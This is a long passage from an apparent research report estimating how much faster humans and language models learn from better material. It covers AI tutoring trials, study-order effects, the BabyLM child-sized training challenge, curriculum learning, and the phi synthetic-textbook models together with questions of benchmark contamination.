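The fleet technicians' 9.6 years of duty were 31 times as long as the 16-week course, but most of that factor comes from replacing years of duty with any organised course. Those 9.6 years were also 14 times as long as the 35-week classroom course, whose graduates were not consistently better or worse than the fleet technicians. Technicians on large ships often specialise, and the equipment faults they see are not chosen for teaching.

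An older Air Force system, Sherlock, produced an even larger ratio. Fletcher and Morrison report that 20 to 25 hours with it improved technicians' diagnosis of difficult and rare faults about as much as four years on the job. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is a ratio of 320 to 400, which is as large as the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. However, a technician may wait years to see a rare fault on the job, while Sherlock can present one after another. The ratio mostly reflects how little of a working day is relevant, which Davidson and Houlden count as a separate factor.

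The Navy results have other weaknesses. The groups were small, and the evaluators did not assign people to them at random, although average scores on the military's aptitude test were similar. The courses also had somewhat different aims. In an exercise where teams built a network, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In a later version for unemployed veterans, 97 of 100 finished, and all but one of those who looked for computing work found it within six months. But that version had no comparison group, and slides from the National Academies list the veterans' average aptitude score as 87.1, well above the middle of a percentile scale.

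The graduates did badly in the security exercise, no better than the classroom group. The Navy had recalled the main security expert soon after the human-taught course began, and less expert substitutes taught much of the subject by lecture. With only four teams in each group, the result could be chance, but it fits the view that expert one-to-one teaching produced the graduates' advantage elsewhere. If they had simply been brighter or keener, they should have done well in security too.

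### Trials of AI tutors

Recent trials of AI tutors are larger and randomised, though most last about an hour. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) taught 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class. The lessons covered surface tension and fluid flow. The class was a demanding comparison, since students worked through problems together while experienced instructors gave feedback. KQED reports that the AI tutor used the same activities and that Kestin gave it the feedback notes prepared for the class.

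Students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor as in class, in a median of 49 minutes rather than 60, which is about 2.5 times as much per minute. The journal version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), describes the gain more cautiously as significantly more learning in less time. The content was nearly the same in both conditions, so the difference probably came from self-pacing and immediate feedback. But each test covered only one lesson, and the gain may not last.

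Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested whether such a lead lasts. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the computer labs allowed AI chatbots, and both groups studied for the same time on average. On a test without AI, students who had been given access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who scored 56.3% (a gain of 0.28 standard deviations). A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who scored 50.0% (0.21 standard deviations).

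Converting these gains into speed requires a guess at what students would have scored without studying. If that score was 30%, the speed-up was about a factor of 1.3 on the day and 1.2 a week later. Only about 70% of the students with access used AI, so the gain for actual users was probably larger. Students who asked for explanations kept their gains, while those who had the chatbot write the essay for them did not.

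Other trials compare AI with human tutors and find similar gains. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people an hour of AI tutoring, expert human tutoring or unrelated videos, and tested them before and after with a graduate school admissions test. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or about 0.38 standard deviations. Human tutoring did about as well, and a model that cost seven cents a session matched it. Because the comparison group got no teaching, the trial can't show how much faster tutoring is than ordinary lessons. It does suggest that having a tutor matters more than whether the tutor is a person or an AI.

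*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports that pupils in British schools solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics after chatting with an AI tutor, and 60.7% after human tutoring. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four studies of surgical skills training, with 268 participants, and reports a small advantage for AI over expert teachers, with low certainty. None of these trials found a tutor, human or AI, who taught several times as well as another competent tutor.

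### The same material in a different order

Better timing and order can help people learn more from the same content. One method is spacing, which spreads study over several sessions. A 2006 review by Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues found that people recalled about 47% of the material after spaced study, 1.3 times the 37% they recalled after studying it all at once. Spacing helps people remember more per hour of study, but it lengthens the time from first lesson to last, so it helps most when the learner has something else to study in between.

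Interleaving mixes problems that need different methods, whereas textbooks usually group problems by method. Doug Rohrer and colleagues (2020) tested it for four months in 54 seventh-grade mathematics classes. On a surprise test a month later, pupils who had practised mostly mixed problems scored 61%, while those who had practised mostly in blocks scored 38%. Part of the advantage may come from mixed practice resembling the test, since both required pupils to work out which method each problem needed. If the pupils started near zero on these problems, interleaving sped up learning by a factor of about 1.6.

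Beginners often learn more when they study solved examples before attempting problems themselves. Xinming Zhu and Herbert Simon (1987) described a Chinese middle-school class that learned from carefully sequenced examples and problems instead of lectures. The class finished a three-year course in algebra and geometry in two years, which is 1.5 times the usual speed. Most experiments cover a much shorter period.

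The opposite order can also work. In *productive failure*, students struggle with a problem before anyone explains the method. *DIY productive failure* reports that this order improved performance in a large undergraduate biology course, even compared with well-tested active teaching. The paper found very few earlier studies with such a strong comparison. The best order seems to depend on what the learner already knows, which limits how much any single fixed sequence could improve learning.

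### How much of the gain comes from better material

The quality factor in Davidson and Houlden's estimate covers only part of what a good tutor provides. Extra hours belong under relevance. Motivation matters a great deal for a bored teenager, but a language model doesn't need it. Feedback is harder to classify. A model receives a correction at every token during training, so it already has a crude form of the feedback that quizzes gave Bloom's pupils. A tutor also chooses the next problem based on the student's latest mistake. Training does not automatically include this, and a developer could count it as better data.

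When students cover much the same content in much the same number of hours, they learn roughly 1.2 to 2.5 times as fast with better order and delivery. The top of that range depends on two physics lessons at Harvard. The Digital Tutor, a complete course redesign with new content and expert tutoring, was at least 2.2 times as fast as a classroom and perhaps 4 to 6 times. Davidson and Houlden's lower figure of 3 is therefore plausible for a complete redesign but high for better order and delivery alone. Ratios in the hundreds appear only when teaching is compared with waiting to gain the same experience on the job.

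These comparisons could understate the possible gain. Most of them set good teaching against competent teaching, while a future expert also spends many relevant hours on confusing textbooks and poor lectures. The Digital Tutor's developers copied the best human tutors they could find, and ideal material could do better. But nobody has taught people this well for the thirty years in the estimate. Early gains might compound, since a student who understands algebra learns calculus faster, or they might fade, as some of the gain in Contractor and Reyes's experiment did within a week.

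## Models trained on a child's share of language

Davidson and Houlden's estimate assumes that everyday experience is poor material for learning. Yet almost every child learns to speak within a few years, without lessons, from unplanned speech containing far fewer words than any commercial chatbot's training data. Either the speech children hear is better material than it seems, or children are very good at learning from poor material. Researchers can test the first explanation by training language models on what children hear.

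### How much language a child receives

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person sees or hears about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training text of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion would be 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion would be a million times, about the same range as Forethought's estimate.

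One objection is that this comparison leaves out the other senses. Patel accepts that sensory input might amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the ratio to around a thousand, and counting more tokens for sight could close the gap entirely. But he points out that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so most sensory input can't be essential. Giving small models pictures along with text has not reliably helped them learn language either, though the models may just be bad at combining the two.

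Another objection is that evolution has already trained the brain. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to store a trained network. It could still encode a good learning algorithm and some useful expectations, such as that objects still exist when out of sight. If so, the child's advantage comes from this inborn algorithm and these expectations rather than from the material it learns from.

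The brain is also larger than any language model, and larger models need less text. Patel uses the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to show how little this explains. When a developer splits a compute budget in the best way, their constants make the model-size term 0.82 times as large as the text term. An infinitely large model would have no model-size term, so the text term could be 1.82 times as large at the same loss. The text term shrinks in proportion to D^0.28, so the saving in text is

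1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. A factor of ten for size and a thousand for the senses would together explain most of the gap, but evidence from blind and deaf people suggests that a thousand is far too high. A large part of the gap probably remains, and it must be due to either the child's material or the child's way of learning.

### The case that childhood is a good curriculum

Adults use simpler sentences, more repetition and a smaller vocabulary with small children than with each other, according to *BabyLM Challenge: Exploring the Effect of Variation Sets* (2024). Four-month-old infants prefer to listen to this child-directed speech, and infants find it easier to divide into words. Parents can also help by making their speech harder later on. In a study that followed 50 children, those whose parents used sophisticated words and told stories gained vocabulary faster afterwards.

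What infants see also changes in a regular way. Linda Smith and colleagues argued in 2018 that infants create a curriculum for themselves as they develop. Faces fill much of a young baby's view, and hands and objects fill more of it as the child learns to sit, reach and move around.

The idea that learning is easier when simple examples come first has a long history in AI. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The network failed when he gave it the full range of sentences from the start, including ones with clauses inside other clauses. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones, or when he initially limited the network's memory and then extended it. Elman called this "starting small", and his results suggested that a child's limitations might help the child learn language.

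Douglas Rohde and David Plaut challenged this result in 1999. Their networks learned similar grammars without starting small. When they made the artificial language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, networks that began with simple sentences learned less well. Networks exposed to the full language from the start could use those restrictions to learn which words belonged together.

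Simplified speech may speed up children's learning, but it can't be strictly necessary for them either. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite research among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. They also cite evidence that direct speech matters a great deal for children learning English and that overheard speech does little.

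### What child-directed speech teaches a model

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 29 million words of transcribed talk between children and caregivers from the CHILDES archive. They trained separate copies on equal amounts of other text, including TinyDialogues, a set of GPT-4-written conversations involving children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. They repeated the comparison with RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

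The grammar test, Zorro, pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one and counts how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. For word meaning, the researchers measured the correlation between the model's similarity scores for pairs of words and people's judgments of how similar the words are.

| Training text | Grammar, GPT-2 | Grammar, RoBERTa | Word meaning, GPT-2 |
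|---|---|---|---|
| Talk with children (CHILDES) | 78.3% | 58.4% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4's conversations (TinyDialogues) | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 60.8% | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 62.6% | 0.38 |
| Mixture of speech, books, subtitles and Wikipedia | 82.9% | 59.4% | 0.42 |

Transcripts of real talk with children taught GPT-2 grammar no better than an encyclopedia did, and they were the worst of the five datasets for teaching word meaning. Their utterances average about four words, compared with 13 in TinyDialogues, and they contain errors and broken-off sentences. About 90% of the transcript archive covers ages two to five, so the models also missed the richer language that older children hear. RoBERTa's success with TinyDialogues supports the idea that cleaner material helps, but GPT-4 wrote those clean and varied conversations, and it had learned to do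 so from a vast amount of other text.

An earlier experiment, however, by Philip Huebner and colleagues in 2021, found that child-directed speech taught a small model more grammar than Wikipedia did, according to *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023). *SLABERT* also suggests that the comparison may have been unfair because it set conversation against formal writing. The result for subtitles fits this explanation, since subtitles are conversation, mostly between adults, and they taught GPT-2 more grammar than child-directed speech did.

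Bazin and colleagues compared results across several studies and found no consistent advantage or disadvantage to training on child-directed speech rather than adult text. In one study, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, or Wikipedia got the same grammar score. In another, a corpus of mostly speech beat Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that adult text may be just as informative, or that children may respond to something a transcript leaves out, such as whether the speaker is their parent.

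### Childhood forwards and backwards

CHILDES records each child's age, so Feng and colleagues could also test whether training in age order helps. They divided the conversations into five blocks by age and had GPT-2 read each block ten times before moving to the next. The grammar score was 75.6% from youngest to oldest, 77.6% from oldest to youngest, and 76.9% in random order. Repeated runs varied by more than one percentage point, so these differences mean little. The scores for word meaning were almost identical, and TinyDialogues showed no benefit from age order either.

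Order within a conversation mattered slightly more. A reply is easier to predict when it follows its question, and shuffling the utterances in each CHILDES conversation lowered GPT-2's grammar score by about one point and RoBERTa's by 2.4. It also hurt performance on word meaning.

The result was different for vision models that Saber Sheybani and colleagues (2023) trained on recordings from cameras worn on infants' heads. Models that saw the recordings in developmental order ended up performing better than models that saw them in reverse. The researchers attributed this to the youngest infants' experience, which is slower and simpler because the babies can't yet move around. A two-year-old's conversation may lack this useful simplicity, since a short utterance such as "put it there" can be impossible to interpret without seeing the scene.

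### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model on a child's quantity of text. The Strict track allows at most 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million, roughly the number a child hears in the first two to five years. About 56% of the original corpus was speech or scripted dialogue, but only 5% was speech directed at children. The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences, as Zorro does, and other tests cover tasks such as answering questions.

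The first challenge attracted 162 models. ELC-BERT, which gives each layer of the network a weighted combination of the outputs of all earlier layers, won both tracks. With 10 million words it scored 80% on BLiMP, while the organisers' best baseline scored 63% with the same amount of text and 75% with 100 million words. Much of this more than tenfold gain in data efficiency came from extra compute. ELC-BERT went through its corpus more than 2,000 times and the baseline only 20 times, so ELC-BERT processed about ten times as many words in total as the baseline with the larger corpus.

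Trained on 100 million words, ELC-BERT even had a higher overall score than Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Taken literally, that is a data multiplier of about 15,000, but the figure depends heavily on the choice of tests. The two models' BLiMP scores were almost equal, and much of ELC-BERT's lead came from a test of whether models rely on grammatical rules rather than superficial patterns. Llama 2 did better on the language-understanding tasks, and it has learned far more about the world than a model could learn from any 100 million words.

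Curricula were the most popular idea in the first challenge. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried one, sorting text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard it was for a model to predict. Warstadt and colleagues report that most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement. One team tested many kinds of curriculum systematically, found no widespread gains and won an award for a compelling negative result. The main exception was the team that won a third, looser track. It trained its model on one source at a time and also created new samples by combining text from different contexts.

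GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, won in 2024. Its makers replaced two thirds of the child-oriented corpus with educational web pages and text from Cosmopedia, the collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. Many teams again used curricula, but Bazin and colleagues report that the organisers found no consistent improvement from ordering the text by hand. More training compute was associated with higher scores.

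The organisers therefore limited repeated training on the same text in 2025. Models could train on at most 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in Strict, counting every repetition, which allowed ten passes over a full-sized corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, again, curricula were the most popular approach and new training objectives and architectures did best. The winner on language tasks in Strict-Small kept changing which words it hid during training, concentrating on those the model predicted poorly. Bazin and colleagues regard this as a kind of curriculum determined by the model itself.

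A new track in 2025 let a stronger model teach a smaller one. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and Llama graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model scored 54.4 on language tasks. An ordinary GPT-2 trained on 100 million words without feedback scored 55.4, and the best baseline in the Strict track scored 63.0. Personal feedback helps human students, but so far it has helped these small models less than a better method of training on text.

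*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 round. By 8 September, a model built by Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carries out research autonomously, led the public Strict-Small leaderboard with a score of 42.25. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system used compact restatements of its text and hid more of the nearby clues, so that the model had to look further back for an answer. The best entry from another team, "WWM curriculum", scored 41.80. Its rank suggests that a curriculum can be part of a competitive model, but there is no way to tell what the ordering contributed without a matching run in random order.

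Wilcox (2025) and the other organisers concluded from the first round that models can learn robust grammatical generalisations from a human amount of text, though not yet by humanlike means. Bazin and colleagues are less impressed. The best BLiMP score they found was 86%, compared with about 90% for individual people. On harder constructions, such as turning statements into questions, models trained on child-sized corpora often did little better than chance. By some estimates, children handle grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing around 50 million words.

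### Letting a model choose the order

Most of the failed curricula used a person's idea of difficulty. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, tried a measure taken from a model's own training. They first trained a model on 10 million words in random order and saved a copy after each of ten passes. For every document, they then calculated the loss gradient, which is the direction in which learning from that document would push the model's parameters. A document's influence is the similarity between its gradient and the average gradient of the whole corpus:

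influence of z = ∇ℓ(z) · average of ∇ℓ(z′) over all documents z′

Here ℓ is the loss. The researchers rescaled the gradients because the raw scores were biased against long documents. A document gets a high score if it pushes the model in the same direction as most of the others, so unusual documents score low. The researchers repeated the calculation for each saved copy of the model, so a document could rank high early in training and low later.

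The team built ten curricula from these scores and trained new models on them. The best curriculum for RoBERTa raised its average test accuracy by 12.42 percentage points over random order. The best one for Llama, a model that predicts the next word, raised its average by 4.62 points. These gains are much larger than those from most earlier curricula, but there are several reasons to doubt that good ordering produced them.

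The gain of 12.42 points came from a design that filtered the data, dropping the least influential half of the documents in each pass and repeating the rest more often in shuffled order. RoBERTa also had a very low baseline on that corpus, scoring 46.6% in random order compared with 54.1% for Llama. An ordinary handmade order, from child-directed speech to adult books, gained almost as much, 11.77 points. Overall, though, orders that moved through the corpus one difficulty level at a time did worse than orders that covered all of it in every pass.

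Sorting from low to high influence was also no more reliable than sorting from high to low. If the gain depended on seeing easy material first, reversing the order should have eliminated it. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that sorting helps because it puts similar documents into the same batch, the group of examples a model learns from in one step. They conclude that the gain may come from the dynamics of training rather than from a closer resemblance to human development.

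The method also takes about three times the compute of ordinary training. It requires a first training run, gradients for ten saved copies and a final run, and calculating a gradient takes about as much compute as training on the same text. Reusing gradients from the first run could reduce this. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of design, corpus and architecture, and picking the best of ten results tends to exaggerate a gain.

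### Whether the premise holds

The claim that ordinary experience is noisy has some support. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, GPT-2 scored 4.6 points higher on Zorro, a grammar test, when trained on the mixed corpus than when trained on talk with children from CHILDES. In the first BabyLM challenge, ten times as much text raised the baseline's grammar score by 12 points and ELC-BERT's by 5. If Zorro scores rise at a similar rate, training on the mixture was equivalent to training on between 2.4 and 8 times as much CHILDES text. This conversion between two tests is crude, but it suggests an advantage nearer to 3 times than to 300. The experiment also used speech to very young children, whereas Davidson and Houlden's future expert spends most of the thirty years at later stages.

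There is much less support for the claim that ordinary experience is badly ordered. If it were, some simple reordering of the training data should have taught the models much more. Reversing or shuffling it made almost no difference to the text models, and the natural order worked better for video. However, a model that reads a fixed transcript misses the order that children create for themselves. They look away when they are bored, ask the same question five times and point at whatever they want named. Children choose much of their day to suit what they already know, even though a recording of it looks disorganised to anyone else.

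Children learn grammar better than these models from a similar number of words, and training the models on the language children hear has not closed the gap. The most likely reason is that children have a better way of learning, as Feng and colleagues conclude.

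## Synthetic textbooks: the phi models and later tests

The developer of a language model can have another model write text designed to teach it, whereas nobody plans the speech a child hears for its teaching value. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li used this method to create TinyStories, a set of stories in simple English from which very small models learned to write coherently. A larger Microsoft Research team that included both of them then applied the idea to programming. Its phi models became the best-known evidence that good training data can replace compute. The first of them outscored a competing model trained with more than 200 times as much compute.

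### How phi-1 learned to program

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, started from the observation that ordinary code is poor study material. Many of the files they looked at made no sense without other files, or did nothing except set constants and lay out windows. Where a file did contain an interesting algorithm, it often sat inside a long, badly documented function. A person would find it frustrating to learn programming this way, and the team suspected that models had the same trouble. They put together three datasets:

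- **Filtered code.** GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples of public Python code for their educational value to a beginner. The team trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and ran it over 35 billion tokens of code, of which it kept about 6 billion.
- **Textbooks.** GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks that mix explanations with short programs.
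- **Exercises.** GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises with solutions, or 180 million tokens. Each one describes a function in words, and the solution is the code.

A model given the same request many times tends to write almost the same textbook each time. The team therefore varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook and the function name in each exercise.

The resulting model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters. It was trained on about eight passes through the filtered code and the textbooks, a total of 51 billion tokens, which took under four days on eight chips. Training on the exercises took another seven hours. The main test was HumanEval, which uses automatic tests to check the programs a model writes for 164 short Python problems. phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5, which wrote the textbooks.

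Training on parts of the data separately showed how much each contributed. A smaller model with 350 million parameters, trained on unfiltered code, levelled off at 12.2% even after 200 billion tokens. Trained on filtered code, it reached 17.7% after about 75 billion tokens, and adding the textbooks raised this to 20.1%. The full-sized model scored 29% before training on the exercises and 51% after. The exercises made up less than 3% of the corpus but produced the largest gain. They also improved skills they didn't cover, such as writing a simple game with an outside software library, which suggests they helped the model use what it had already learned.

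### The implied compute multiplier

Gunasekar and colleagues list the size and training text of rival models, so the 6ND rule gives a rough compute figure for each.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens read | Training FLOPs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 before the exercises | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 4.0 × 10^20 | 29% |
| Replit, fine-tuned | 2.7 billion | 525 billion | 8.5 × 10^21 | 30.5% |
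| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1 billion | 577 billion | 5.6 × 10^22 | 29.3% |
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 54 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 50.6% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 9.3 × 10^22 | 33.6% |

Before it was trained on the exercises, phi-1 scored about the same as Replit's model with 21 times less compute, and about the same as CodeGen-Mono with 140 times less. The finished phi-1 scored higher than StarCoder with 220 times less compute. It used less compute because it was 12 times smaller and was trained on 19 times fewer tokens. Only 7 billion of those tokens were distinct, so by that count its corpus was about 140 times smaller than StarCoder's.

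These ratios are close to the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, but they reflect more than the quality of the material. phi-1 learned Python and little else, while StarCoder also had to learn many other languages. If only a tenth of StarCoder's compute had gone into Python, the multiplier for Python alone would be nearer 22. Davidson and Houlden would count most of that difference under relevance. The team's own comparison on the smaller model is fairer, since both versions had the same design and purpose. It gives no exact multiplier, because the model trained on unfiltered code levelled off below the other's score, even after training on 2.7 times as much text.

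### Contamination and practice for the test

Each HumanEval problem describes a function, and the model must write the code for it. phi-1's training exercises have the same form, and GPT-3.5, which generated them, may well have been trained on HumanEval or similar problems. A critic could therefore argue that phi-1 was trained for this particular test, or even on its answers.

Gunasekar and colleagues looked for shared runs of 13 words between the problems and the exercises and found four, all coincidental. They then searched for similar meaning and program structure and found many more resemblances. When they removed up to 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises on this basis and retrained the model, its score fell from 50.6% to about 45%. StarCoder scored 41.5% with its best-performing prompt.

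They also divided the HumanEval problems by whether the original exercises contained something similar. On the 116 problems with a close match, phi-1 scored 59.5% and StarCoder 45.7%. On the 48 without one, phi-1 scored 29.2% and StarCoder 31.2%. A stricter definition of a match leaves 93 problems without one, and StarCoder was about two points ahead on those as well. phi-1's lead therefore came from problems that resembled its exercises.

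A second team, which had not seen the exercises, wrote 50 unusual new problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Before training on the exercises, phi-1 scored 37%, the same as Replit's model before fine-tuning and one point below CodeGen-Mono.

So phi-1 did about as well as its rivals on unfamiliar problems. That still leaves the compute saving in place, because a multiplier compares compute at equal performance. The contamination objection removes phi-1's lead over StarCoder but not the factor of 220, which depends much more on how narrow phi-1 was. Gunasekar and colleagues report other signs of narrowness, including that phi-1 did substantially worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes and knew little about less common software libraries.

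Even without leaked answers, developers can tune models to benchmarks by writing training text that targets whatever the popular tests measure. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, guesses that this makes software progress look faster than it is, but only slightly, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

### From phi-1.5 to phi-4

The next model, phi-1.5, applied the method to common sense and general knowledge. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5, which also had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, was comparable to models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on nearly all the benchmarks. The team also trained a version only on filtered web pages. That version beat every existing model of similar size, so filtering alone explained part of the success. A version trained on both the web pages and the synthetic text matched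 models five times as large.

Later versions used the web more. phi-3 trained first on filtered web text and then on a mostly synthetic mixture. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The training mixture was 40% synthetic text, 20% computer code (some of it also synthetic), 15% rewritten web pages, 15% unaltered web pages, and 10% books, papers and similar sources. The synthetic category contained only 290 billion distinct tokens, so phi-4 trained on them about 14 times.

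By then the synthetic text was no longer mainly textbooks. The team created 50 types of dataset, usually by giving a model a good passage and having it write exercises, discussions or worked reasoning based on it. Abdin and colleagues explain why such text may be easier to learn from. A person who has worked out a mathematical solution on scrap paper may write the final answer first. A model that learns by predicting the next token then has to predict the answer before any of the steps. A language model writes each token based on the ones before it, so its solutions contain fewer such leaps.

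| Test | phi-3 (14 billion) | phi-4 (14 billion) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 67.8 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.9 | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

phi-4 was far better at reasoning than phi-3, which had the same number of parameters, and worse at recalling facts. Some of the drop on SimpleQA may come from later training that discourages guessing, since Abdin and colleagues included examples meant to reduce made-up answers. But an experiment on the training text itself pointed the same way. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on synthetic text alone and compared it with phi-3. It gained 12.1 points on HumanEval and lost 14.8 on TriviaQA, a quiz of general knowledge.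 When rewritten web pages made up half the corpus, the loss was 7.7 points.

In shorter trial runs, a mixture with more synthetic text than phi-4's scored 0.8 points higher on average across the benchmarks but three points lower on TriviaQA. The team kept the web pages. A few hundred billion tokens of exercises can demonstrate a method of reasoning thousands of times, but they leave out most of the obscure facts on the web.

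To answer the charge of contamination, the team tested phi-4 on American mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting its training data. It scored higher than several much larger models. This rules out memorised answers, but not heavy preparation for this kind of problem. Such preparation builds real skill, but a multiplier based on competition problems may not hold for other work.

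Microsoft has begun to replace the phi line in its own products. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reports that Aion Instruct replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser in November 2026. Microsoft describes the new model as smaller and faster, with comparable quality on everyday web tasks.

### A controlled comparison with web text

The phi models differ from their rivals in many ways besides their data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) removed these differences by training more than 1,000 models with the same design and training procedure. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens.

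The baseline was an unfiltered crawl of the web. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produced three kinds of synthetic text from pages in the same crawl. Two were rephrasings, one in the style of an encyclopedia article and one as questions and answers. For the third, Mistral wrote a ten-chapter textbook outline from a web page and then wrote each chapter from the outline, usually with exercises. The pages were a random sample, so some textbooks had odd subjects, such as the spring training of the Baltimore Orioles, a baseball team. Each kind of text made up none, a third, two thirds or all of a training corpus. The team then measured the loss on 15 outside collections of English text.

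Models trained only on synthetic textbooks had a notably higher loss than models trained on raw web pages. Models trained on a corpus that was two thirds textbooks also did worse than those trained on web pages. When textbooks made up one third of the corpus, models with a billion parameters overtook those trained on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but this advantage appeared to shrink in larger models.

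Rephrased text did better, but only when mixed with web pages. Training on it alone was no faster than training on web pages. A mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of article-style rephrasings was about 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

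Some theorists expect models trained on the output of other models to lose rare words and ideas, an effect called model collapse. Kang and colleagues saw a similar effect with synthetic textbooks but not with rephrased pages, perhaps because a rephrased page keeps the variety of its source. When a model writes a textbook from an outline, any variety has to come from the outline and the model's own tendencies.

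They also tested whether a more capable generator writes better material. Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrased the same pages, and a model with a billion parameters trained on the results. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was consistently better than text from the smallest one. The largest generator brought no further improvement, and its encyclopedia-style text was worse. This experiment did not include textbooks, where the generator has to supply the facts itself, so size and accuracy could matter more there. In 2023, Gunasekar and colleagues noticed many errors in GPT-3.5's textbooks and expected significant gains from using GPT-4.

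### Why loss and benchmarks can disagree

Training on synthetic textbooks alone gives a worse loss than training on raw web text, yet a small model trained mostly on textbooks can rival much larger models on benchmarks. These results can both be right because loss measures how well a model predicts every token in the test text, while a benchmark scores only its answers.

Kang and colleagues found that some of the highest losses were on tokens that are common in the test text but rare in the training text, such as blank lines and Danish or Turkish words. Suppose such tokens make up 1% of a text, and a model trained on textbooks gives each of them a probability a thousand times too low. The loss on each of these tokens rises by ln(1000), or about 6.9, so the average loss over the text rises by 0.069. These errors have no effect on whether the model can solve an equation, but for a model with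 a loss of 3, they cancel nearly half the reduction in loss from doubling its parameters, by Kaplan and colleagues' rule.

The choice of test text also mattered. Kang and colleagues left out code and mathematics, the subjects in which the phi models had improved most. Their test collections included court opinions, patents, film subtitles and novels, none of which read much like a textbook. A model trained on textbooks may well do poorly on patents because it hasn't learned their style, even if it has learned the science.

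Benchmarks are biased in the other direction, towards corpora that share their format. A model trained on web pages may have learned an answer but fail to produce it in the required form. Benchmarks are still the better guide to how fast a learner gains useful ability, because predicting blank lines well isn't useful. But the tests have to be broad, or a narrow corpus will look more valuable than it is.

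In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested synthetic textbooks as a small part of a larger training mixture. Their system gathered passages on each of about 15,000 subjects, sorted them by topic, planned a table of contents and wrote every section from several source passages. It produced 686,000 books, totaling 32 billion tokens. They then trained models further on 200 billion tokens of text, 8% of which was books. Models trained with the synthetic books averaged 55.9 across 28 benchmarks, compared with 54.8 for those trained with the ordinary books previously in the mixture.

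In the most informative comparison, Tao and colleagues used the same sections as separate documents, so the model read the same sentences but never a whole book. The average was 54.9, and it was the same when they randomly joined sections from different books into documents of the original length. Rewriting the source passages one by one gave 54.7. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on keeping related sections together in a sensible order. The gain was small, however, and they trained only one model for each version of the corpus, though the three versions they tried with a second model, Llama3-8B, ranked in the same order.

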